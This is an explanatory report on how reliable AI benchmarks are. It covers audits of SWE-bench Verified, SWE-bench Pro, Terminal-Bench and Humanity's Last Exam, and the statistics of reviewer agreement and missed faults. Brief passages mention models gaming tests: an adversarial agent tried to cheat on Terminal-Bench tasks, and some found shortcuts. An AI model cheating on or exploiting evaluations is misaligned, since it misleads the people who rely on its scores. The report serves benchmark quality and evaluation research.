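The 100% baseline on ARC-AGI-3 comes only from people who finished each level, so a typical player would score well below it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, far below the baseline but only about ten points below that estimate.

It matters much less for the strongest models now. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It has passed both the average tester and the median finisher, though some of the fastest players may still have beaten it on particular levels.

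The choice of human standard makes a larger difference on ARC-AGI-2, where the panel as a group solved every task but the average person scored about 66%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task, which can explain the gap. If ten people each have a 66% chance of solving a task, at least two will solve it more than 99.9% of the time.

When AI overtook people on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which figure is used for human performance. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that GPT-5.2, at 52.9%, roughly matched the average tester, using the post's own lower estimate of the human average. AI did not reach the 66% figure until a later model, and even GPT-6.2, at 95.8%, has not matched the whole panel's 100%.

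As with ARC-AGI-3, the panel's result is good evidence that the tasks are fair but a poor standard for judging a single AI system, because a panel of AI systems would also solve more tasks than any one of its members.

Even the average depends on who took part. The foundation describes the testers as members of the public without special training, but according to the LessWrong post, it appears to have called them "STEM professionals" elsewhere. If many of them were, the 66% average may be too high for the general population. The foundation has published the testing data, so critics can at least calculate the averages themselves.

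## How many faults survive expert checking?

Anyone who compares AI with people on a set of tasks assumes that the tasks are sound. Auditors test this by searching benchmarks for faults after release. In benchmarks that experts had already reviewed, auditors have reported faults in between a sixth and two-thirds of the tasks. Much of that range comes from differences in which tasks they examined and what they counted as a fault.

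The main case is SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs published in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a problem. The agent gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a fix. The grader then runs tests hidden from the agent. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

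The projects' developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion the agent can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored one of its options. The hidden test required the function to show a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing the fix. An agent that made the option work without adding that warning would fail.

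### The 2024 review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with particular care. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. They could also report any other major problem.

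OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three reviewers rated it 2 or more. The reviewers found unclear issues in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. That left about 540 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The removal of hard tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which fits better with the removal of impossible tasks.

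OpenAI admitted that its rule probably discarded some good tasks, but accepted this so it could be more confident in the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. Its estimate was this low partly because three people had checked every task.

### The 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

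They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour not described in the issue. The other seven had various problems.

One faulty task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked for diagrams to show the data types that programmers write in their code. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a programmer who solved the problem without creating a function of that name would fail. Another task came from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

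Each of the 82 tasks had passed review by three people in 2024, any one of whom could have removed it. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty, well above Epoch AI's upper estimate.

One likely reason is that the reviewers judged the tasks without having to solve them, and may not have thought of the different fixes other people would write. In 2024 they also had few good AI attempts to learn from, since the best agents solved only 20% of the original benchmark. By 2026, auditors could examine cases where capable models had written reasonable fixes and failed.

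Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks only for overly strict tests. They gave each task's issue and tests to two AI models and flagged the task if both thought some reasonable fix would fail the tests. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If those rates held across the benchmark, the missed tasks and false alarms would roughly cancel, and the true share would also be about 23%. But the known tasks were clear cases, and the pair may do worse on borderline ones.

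Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had an AI model loosen the strict requirements and re-ran 2,186 fixes from leading agents, all of which had failed the original tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

A looser test lets more fixes through even if the original was fair. To allow for this, the researchers also had the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the fixes that had failed the original tests passed the looser ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the fixes that the researchers inspected handled the reported problem but missed a related case that the original test covered. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete too. Counting all of the 61% as correct would raise agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

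### Leaked answers

OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had been trained on some of the answers. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for 15 rounds to see how much they had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the fix from only the task's ID.

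A reviewer can't find this fault by inspecting the task, because the leak is in the model's training data. The leak also raises scores, while unfair tests lower them.

The two faults can also combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django, the web framework, had added this setting in about version 4.1. An equally skilled model that didn't recall the name would probably have failed, so the unfair test makes a task like this measure memory instead of programming skill.

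In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. The tasks are longer, and each has a description that people wrote for the benchmark, with a list of requirements and the names of any new functions. These details should have prevented faults like the one in the pylint task. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

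OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software first examined the descriptions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways.

In the agent-assisted review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times for each task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision on whether the task was broken. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged to be broken.

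For the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the software's analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

It sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
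|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the description doesn't require | Lower |
| Underspecified prompt | The description omits something that the tests check and a solver couldn't reasonably infer | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes | Higher |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to behaviour that the tests reject | Lower |

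The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Agents may find this fault harder to notice because it doesn't produce a failed attempt for them to investigate.

In OpenAI's example of a misleading prompt, the task is to turn entries in a book's table of contents into text. The description specifies the spacing exactly and gives an example that begins with one space, but the hidden tests expect two. A solver who copies the example's spacing will fail. Web pages normally display two spaces as one, so a reviewer who read the task in a browser may have seen no difference.

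The 34.1% figure is correct only if the software missed no broken tasks. The other 445 tasks got no such human review. If 5% of them were broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks, to 37%. If 20% were broken, the total would be 46%.

A model can still pass a task that the engineers considered broken. They considered 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed the missing detail or found the answer online.

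OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about five months after making it. It now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, rather than adapting tests written for other purposes.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that tests are unfair, since its own models lose marks on them. Scale AI had an interest in showing that tests were fair, yet it changed or removed even more tasks.

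### The corrected version of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. In total, they changed or removed 480 of the original tasks, or 66%.

AI agents did much of the searching. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults, each working in a programming language they used professionally. If a test checked for behaviour that the description left out, they added that behaviour to the description; they did not change tests to match descriptions. If the test was wrong or too weak, they usually discarded the task.

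A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution, then tried to solve the task from the new description alone. The team kept the repair only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests. The second engineer thus served as a pilot player, directly testing whether the description contained enough information.

One repaired task involved a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, the description required it to use the folder's name, which gave "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No AI system had solved the task before the repair. Once the description required removing ".app", all five systems the researchers compared solved it.

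The 66% figure is roughly double OpenAI's estimate, mainly because Dan and colleagues counted any task with a change to its own files. In 228 of the 391 repaired tasks, the change concerned only the grading files or facts about the environment. For example, some scripts that used to run a whole project's tests now run only the relevant ones. Some of these changes prevented crashes, so they could affect scores, but OpenAI's four types don't clearly cover them.

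Another 21 changes or removals fall under "miscellaneous", where the team either reworded a sound description or dropped a task without a confirmed fault. Without these two groups, 231 tasks remain, or 32% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may have flagged different tasks.

The repairs also show why reading a task isn't enough to find its faults. In one audit, an AI agent compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the results, which flagged 161 tasks. In another, an AI model examined failed attempts by four AI systems and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some faults became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

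After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%), and at least one leading model solved each task. These results are strong evidence that few of the remaining tasks reject correct work. They are weaker evidence on whether any accept incomplete work, since that would also raise scores. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks whose tests were insufficient, but a weak test is easy to miss when every model passes it.

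### Terminal-Bench 2

The developers of Terminal-Bench could also learn from several problems that users had found in the first version, released in May 2025. One task involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced a harder version that November, with "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification" of every task.

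Human review took about three hours per task, or nearly 270 hours for all 89 tasks. The developers also had an adversarial AI agent try to cheat on each one. Even so, within months the project's public pages listed more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. The later searches for shortcuts also found some that the adversarial agent had missed.

The maintainers then proposed repairs to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues used the proposal to test their automated auditor. They set aside four tasks with simple fixes and counted 21 separate faults in the other 18. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks outside the proposal. Wang and colleagues checked its findings on seven of these tasks by hand and fully agreed with eight of the 11 findings.

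By version 2.1, which Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May, the list of repairs had grown to 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark. Users had already identified about half of them. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that had published its own corrected version of the benchmark, helped fix 11 of the tasks.

Some of these faults arose after the release, so the original reviewers didn't miss them. Buchanan and colleagues found that later changes, such as new versions of software that the tasks relied on, had affected 12 of the 28 tasks. The maintainers put this number at nine in their announcement. On the higher count, the other 16 tasks, or 18% of the benchmark, must have had a fault from the start, and some of the 12 may have had one too.

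Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The overall ranking changed little, but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards. The original tests had often rejected valid solutions.

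The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that these agents rarely solved anyway, and some repairs made the tests stricter. Repairs that help strong agents can therefore slightly lower weak agents' scores, which widens the gap between them.

The benchmark has since reached version 4.0. Terminal-Bench reports that this update fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them for unresolved quality or compatibility problems and two because solutions had become public. Users must now run the agents again when the first digit of the version number changes, but need only regrade the old attempts when the second digit changes. If only the third digit changes, the old scores remain valid.

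### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have found similar fault rates in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, even though questions with fixed answers might seem easier to check because they need no software or hidden tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes how the organisers built the exam.

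Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the chance to be co-authors. The organisers first gave each question to several leading AI models and normally let it through only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these against a rubric and suggested improvements, and a second round of approval settled the final set.

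After launch, the organisers offered rewards for finding errors. The benchmark's results page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, says the organisers removed every error the public had correctly reported and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, then audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. The audit used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on how the reader interpreted the question.

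FutureHouse blamed how the organisers selected questions. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. GPQA's expert checkers, by contrast, had to attempt every question.

The rule that models must fail each question makes this worse. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question almost always passes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. If models correctly answer four-fifths of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions, even though nobody has cheated.

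The organisers responded with their own check of a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. When they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's result. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was therefore about how many objections a question needed to count as faulty.

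FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. The most extensive correction since then comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

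The 27% includes only questions where the researchers found no problem with the wording or answer and no serious ambiguity, so the share of original answers that are correct may be higher. The uncertain group includes questions that would need a rarer kind of expert, and questions from subjects where it is hard to establish a single right answer. Some of these may be sound.

Some of the revised questions may have had correct answers to begin with. The eight AI models that Zhai and colleagues tested gained 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, but only 7 to 10 points overall. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the set. This rough estimate is much closer to the figures for chemistry and biology than the 46% is.

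Alibaba also develops AI models, so it benefits if the corrected scores are higher. The researchers did guard against rewriting questions to suit the models. Two teams of experts independently proposed a repair for each faulty question, other experts chose the final version, and the repair was not supposed to change what the question tested.

### What the fault rate depends on

These audits are difficult to compare, because hardly any two of them chose their tasks in the same way or counted the same things:

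| Audit | Tasks examined | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | Any one of three developers reported a serious problem | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI, 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | Engineers found a serious problem and another team confirmed it | 59% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Two AI judges agreed that the tests would reject a reasonable fix | 23% |
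| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 that software had flagged, out of 731 | Engineers judged the task to be broken | 34% of all 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues | All 731 | The team changed the task's own files or removed it | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, its maintainers | All 89 | The maintainers made a repair | 31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the answer | About 30% |

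The choice of tasks explains most of the gap between the two results for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found faults in 59% of the tasks it examined, but these were tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If 5% of the unexamined tasks were also faulty, the total would be 20%, close to the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu found for strict tests alone.

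The fault rate among failed tasks also rises as models improve, even if nobody changes the benchmark. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are impossible and the rest are sound. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 291 tasks, 28% of them impossible. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 103, 80% of them impossible. An auditor who studies the better model's failures will think the benchmark is much worse.

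That auditor will also overlook faults that help models, because a task whose tests accept an incomplete fix rarely appears among the failures. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier study in which stronger tests added to SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted. Since a benchmark can have both kinds of fault, someone who audits only the failures may correctly find that some scores are too low, while someone who audits only the passes may correctly find that some are too high.

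The definition of a fault matters as much. Aggarwal and Hu told their AI judges to flag any test that would reject a reasonable fix, even if most programmers would write the fix the test accepts. As a result, the judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the leading agents had solved. These tests are unfair in principle, but they seldom make an agent fail. An auditor interested only in distorted scores could leave them out.

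In repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues counted a time limit as a fault if the reference solution or the grader couldn't run reliably within it, or if it cut off an agent's valid solution. Where necessary, they raised the limit to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and grader needed. After the repairs, more than half of failed attempts still ran out of time.

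Some of those agents were capable of the work but slow. Under the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another, and most of the gap disappeared when it had up to 32 times as long. Whether the normal limits are a fault depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure speed. In version 4.0, the maintainers gave every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time. By that standard, many of the limits left in place by the earlier repairs were too short.

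## How many reviewers are enough, and how well do they agree?

Serious faults remained in SWE-bench Verified even though three people reviewed each task. Adding more reviewers helps less than one would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates, because a fourth and fifth reviewer tend to miss the same faults as the first three.

### Why extra reviewers find less than expected

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *d* of noticing a particular fault. The calculation is the same as for independent players attempting a game, so the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is:

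1 − (1 − *d*)^n

If *d*, the chance that one reviewer finds a given fault, is 0.26 for every fault, five reviewers will find 78% of the faults on average. But some faults are much easier to see than others. Suppose *d* is 0.5 for half the faults, such as a missing file, and 0.02 for the other half, such as a test that rejects an unusual but correct solution. The average is still 0.26, but five reviewers would find 97% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. To find 80% of all the faults, the developer would need six reviewers in the first case and 46 in the second.

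The formula is best known from usability testing, in which specialists look for features of a program that confuse its users. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies. Specialists watched people use a program in five of the studies, and evaluators inspected it themselves in the other six. The chance that one user or evaluator would reveal a typical problem averaged 31%, but ranged from 12% to 58% across the studies. Five people would find 84% of the problems at the average rate, but only 47% at the lowest. The popular rule that five users are enough comes from the 84% figure.

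When Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of testing against the value of finding problems, the best number of people was between 7 and 21, depending on the method and the size of the project. They recommended about five for teams that had little money or planned to fix the first problems and test again. A benchmark developer is in a similar position if they send repaired tasks to new reviewers, but not if they review each task only once before publishing it.

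They knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but argued that a single average rate was enough, because several independent streams of random discoveries add up to another random stream. That is true of the total number of discoveries, but many of those are repeats of the easy faults, which raise the average without revealing anything new.

Schmettow (2012), in *Sample Size in Usability Studies*, showed how much the number of inspections needed depends on the model, using an earlier study in which 17 inspections had found 88 problems. The simple formula implies that 11 inspections are enough to find 80% of the problems. Correcting for problems that nobody had found raises the number to 16, and also allowing some problems to be harder to see than others raises it to 56. This last model fitted the data best, and it implied that the 17 inspections had missed another 74 problems.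 One warning sign was that 41 of the 88 problems had each been noticed by only one inspector. Schmettow doesn't propose 56 as a new rule, and doubts that any single number would suit every study.

Using better reviewers can help more than adding reviewers. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three groups separately evaluated a telephone banking system with 16 known problems. On average, a person without special training found 22% of the problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of system 60%. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) calls the last group "double experts". By the simple formula, two double experts would find about as many problems as seven or eight untrained people. The equivalent for a SWE-bench task would be a programmer who knows both the project and how graders go wrong.

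### Estimating what everyone missed

Developers can plant ordinary faults as well as shortcuts, and use the share that reviewers find to estimate how many real faults remain undetected. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 50 real faults, and reviewers have missed about 20 of them.

The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this method for testing programs in 1972. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a later objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. Benchmark developers could instead plant real faults from earlier audits, such as the pylint test that required an unmentioned function name, as long as the reviewers hadn't heard of them. Even these may be easier to find than average, because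 somebody has already found them.

The other method compares two independent lists. Suppose one reviewer lists 30 faults and another lists 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first list, so the second list probably contains about half of all the faults, which makes 50 in total:

30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the reviewers found 40 different faults, and the capture-recapture method gives an estimate of about ten more that they missed. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

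Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there were another 20 faults that neither reviewer could ever notice, the two lists would not change and the formula would still give 50. Faults that are hard to see have a similar effect. If the earlier example had 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, each reviewer would find about 26, with 12 or 13 in common, and the formula would give about 54 faults instead of 100. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the instructions and the other on the tests, so that their lists hardly overlap.

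The records of *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends SWE-bench to seven more programming languages, show how large the error can be. Its developers hired 68 reviewers, and two of them independently judged each of 2,456 candidate tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reanalyses their judgements. Its counts imply that both reviewers objected to the tests in 458 tasks and only one did in another 333. If each inadequate set of tests counts as one fault, the formula suggests that both reviewers missed at most about 60 faults.

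But when two of the researchers went through the tasks whose tests both reviewers had accepted, they removed 384. They were looking for only one fault, a test that demands an exact error message the description doesn't give. They also dropped tasks on which they couldn't agree, so some of the 384 may not be faulty. Even so, the gap is far too large to be chance. Many reviewers evidently thought it was fair to demand exact wording, and a second reviewer who thinks the same can't correct the first one's mistake.

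Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. Briand and colleagues used lists of defects that NASA professionals had made when inspecting written software requirements. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five inspectors, the best versions, which allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, had a typical error between 5% and 16%. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found that using an organisation's past inspections to correct the remaining error has limits in both theory and practice.

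Many benchmarks have only two or three reviewers per task. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) used simulations to test whether two inspectors' lists of defects could at least help a team decide whether to inspect a document again. A version of the capture-recapture formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. The paper also cites a review in which software inspections caught 57% of defects on average, and an experiment in which four inspectors did little better than two.

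If two reviewers' lists of faults suggest that many more remain, the developer should arrange another review, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Having more people review every task is expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites a cost of about $100 per task. It would be cheaper to have six people review a random 50 of 500 tasks and use their lists to estimate how much an ordinary two-person review misses. That would take 300 reviews, compared with 3,000 if all six reviewed every task.

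### How differently experts see the same system

Reviewers can disagree a great deal even when they look at the same evidence. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched recordings of the same four sessions and together listed 93 problems. Only 20% of the problems were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. Severe problems were easier to spot, but still only 41% of those were found by all four.

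Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen then reviewed 11 such studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003). They measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. For the lists of 30 and 25 faults above, this would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. Average agreement in the 11 studies ranged from 5% to 65%, and both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed. Hertzum and Jacobsen partly blamed vague procedures and vague definitions of a problem. In a later study, *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals analysed the same recordings, and each reported on average a third of the problems that the nine reported together.

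Sauro later collected 33 results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median agreement of 27%. The median was 59% where the evaluators had watched the same sessions, so many of the low figures partly reflect differences in what the evaluators saw. Only one of the studies explained how it decided whether two differently worded descriptions referred to the same problem, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from how the descriptions were matched.

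Sauro also argues that disagreement can be useful, because evaluators who notice different things find more problems between them. This is a good argument when the aim is to find faults, but not when reviewers have to decide whether a task is fit for use. If one accepts the task and the other rejects it, they can't both be right.

### Agreement corrected for chance

When reviewers give each task a simple verdict, the percentage of matching verdicts can make them look more consistent than they are. If two reviewers each flag one task in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of the tasks, mostly because both pass nearly everything. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

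kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The verdicts on whether *Multi-SWE-bench* descriptions were clear enough make a good example. Both reviewers flagged 87 of the 2,456 tasks as unclear, neither flagged 1,956, and one of the two flagged the other 413. They therefore agreed on 83.2% of tasks. On average, a reviewer flagged 12% of the tasks. Two people flagging at random at that rate would both flag 1.4% of tasks and both pass 77.5%, so they would agree on about 79%. Kappa is then:

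(0.832 − 0.790) / (1 − 0.790) = 0.20

For 86% of tasks, the reviewers agreed on whether the tests were adequate. This was only slightly more than before, but kappa was 0.64. They flagged twice as many tasks for inadequate tests and much more often flagged the same ones.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item deserves the same label, so readers need the raw agreement rate as well. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers marked which kinds of information each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified contained. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether an issue contained a summary, yet kappa was close to zero because almost every issue had one and they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

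### Published figures for AI benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks report how well their reviewers agreed. For *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-science data, two reviewers decided whether to accept each of 50 sample items. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected set of data-engineering tasks, reviewers decided whether a failure was the agent's fault or the benchmark's. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), reviewers judged whether a research idea was specified well enough to program. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, three reviewers decided which of 369 tasks were eligible under a rule excluding tasks that need the internet while the agent works.

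| Benchmark | What reviewers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Clarity of the issue | 77% | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| SWE-bench | Adequacy of the tests | 72% | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | Clarity of the issue | 83% | 0.20 |
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | Adequacy of the tests | 86% | 0.64 |
| *TerraBench* | Whether to accept an item | 88% | 0.69 |
| *IdeaAMBIG* | Whether an idea is ready to program | – | 0.84 and 0.92 |
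| *ELT-Bench-Verified* | Who is to blame for a failure | – | 0.85 |
| *cua-speedrun* | Whether a task is eligible | 98% to 99% | 0.96 |

The first four rows are calculated from the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. Those counts show how many SWE-bench tasks the three reviewers disagreed on, but not whether one or two of them objected, so kappa could be anywhere in the range. *IdeaAMBIG* has two figures because it reports real and artificial examples separately.

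Reviewers agreed most when they had a concrete rule to apply, and least on whether a GitHub issue was clear enough. Reviewers can judge clarity consistently if they have detailed guidelines, as they did in *IdeaAMBIG*. But a programmer who can guess what an issue means may not notice that another programmer couldn't. Asking someone to solve the task from the description alone, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-bench Pro, tests clarity more directly than asking another reviewer for an opinion.

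High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. All three reviewers accepted the tests in 660 SWE-bench tasks, but *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removed 148 of them, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't specify.

Some of the best-known reviews seem to have no published figures on how often reviewers agreed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which used five engineers per task, reports how many SWE-bench Pro tasks they judged to be broken, but apparently not how often they agreed. Agreement figures also seem to be missing for the human reviews of Terminal-Bench 2 and AISI's cyber tests.

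### How the voting rule changes the fault rate

The same votes can produce very different fault rates, depending on how they are combined. For SWE-bench, OpenAI used the strictest of three reviewers' labels, so one objection was enough. By this rule, 38% of the issues were unclear and 61% of the tests were unfair. Requiring all three reviewers to object would have lowered the figures to 4% and 19%.

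None of these is automatically the true rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and each of three reviewers independently flags 60% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones:

| Rule | Faulty tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Reported fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer objects | 187 | 217 | 40% |
| At least two object | 130 | 22 | 15% |
| All three object | 43 | 1 | 4% |
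| Any one objects, then an adjudicator decides correctly 90% of the time | 168 | 22 | 19% |

Using the strictest label suits a developer with enough tasks to discard some good ones, as OpenAI had. But it is a poor way to estimate a fault rate, and it gets worse with more reviewers. With ten reviewers, it would flag 65% of the sound tasks.

Majority voting has the opposite weakness, because when a fault is hard to spot, the reviewers who miss it can outvote those who notice it. If each of five reviewers has a 26% chance of spotting a fault, at least one of them will spot it 78% of the time, but three or more will do so only 11% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. A vote makes more sense after someone has pointed out the suspected fault, because the others then only have to judge whether it is real.

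Under escalation, a single reviewer's objection sends a task to an adjudicator, who examines the disputed point. In the example, the adjudicator looks at 404 tasks instead of all 1,000 and brings the reported rate of faulty tasks close to the true 20%. The 13 faulty tasks that nobody flagged never reach the adjudicator, so escalation can't correct for the kinds of fault that all the reviewers miss.

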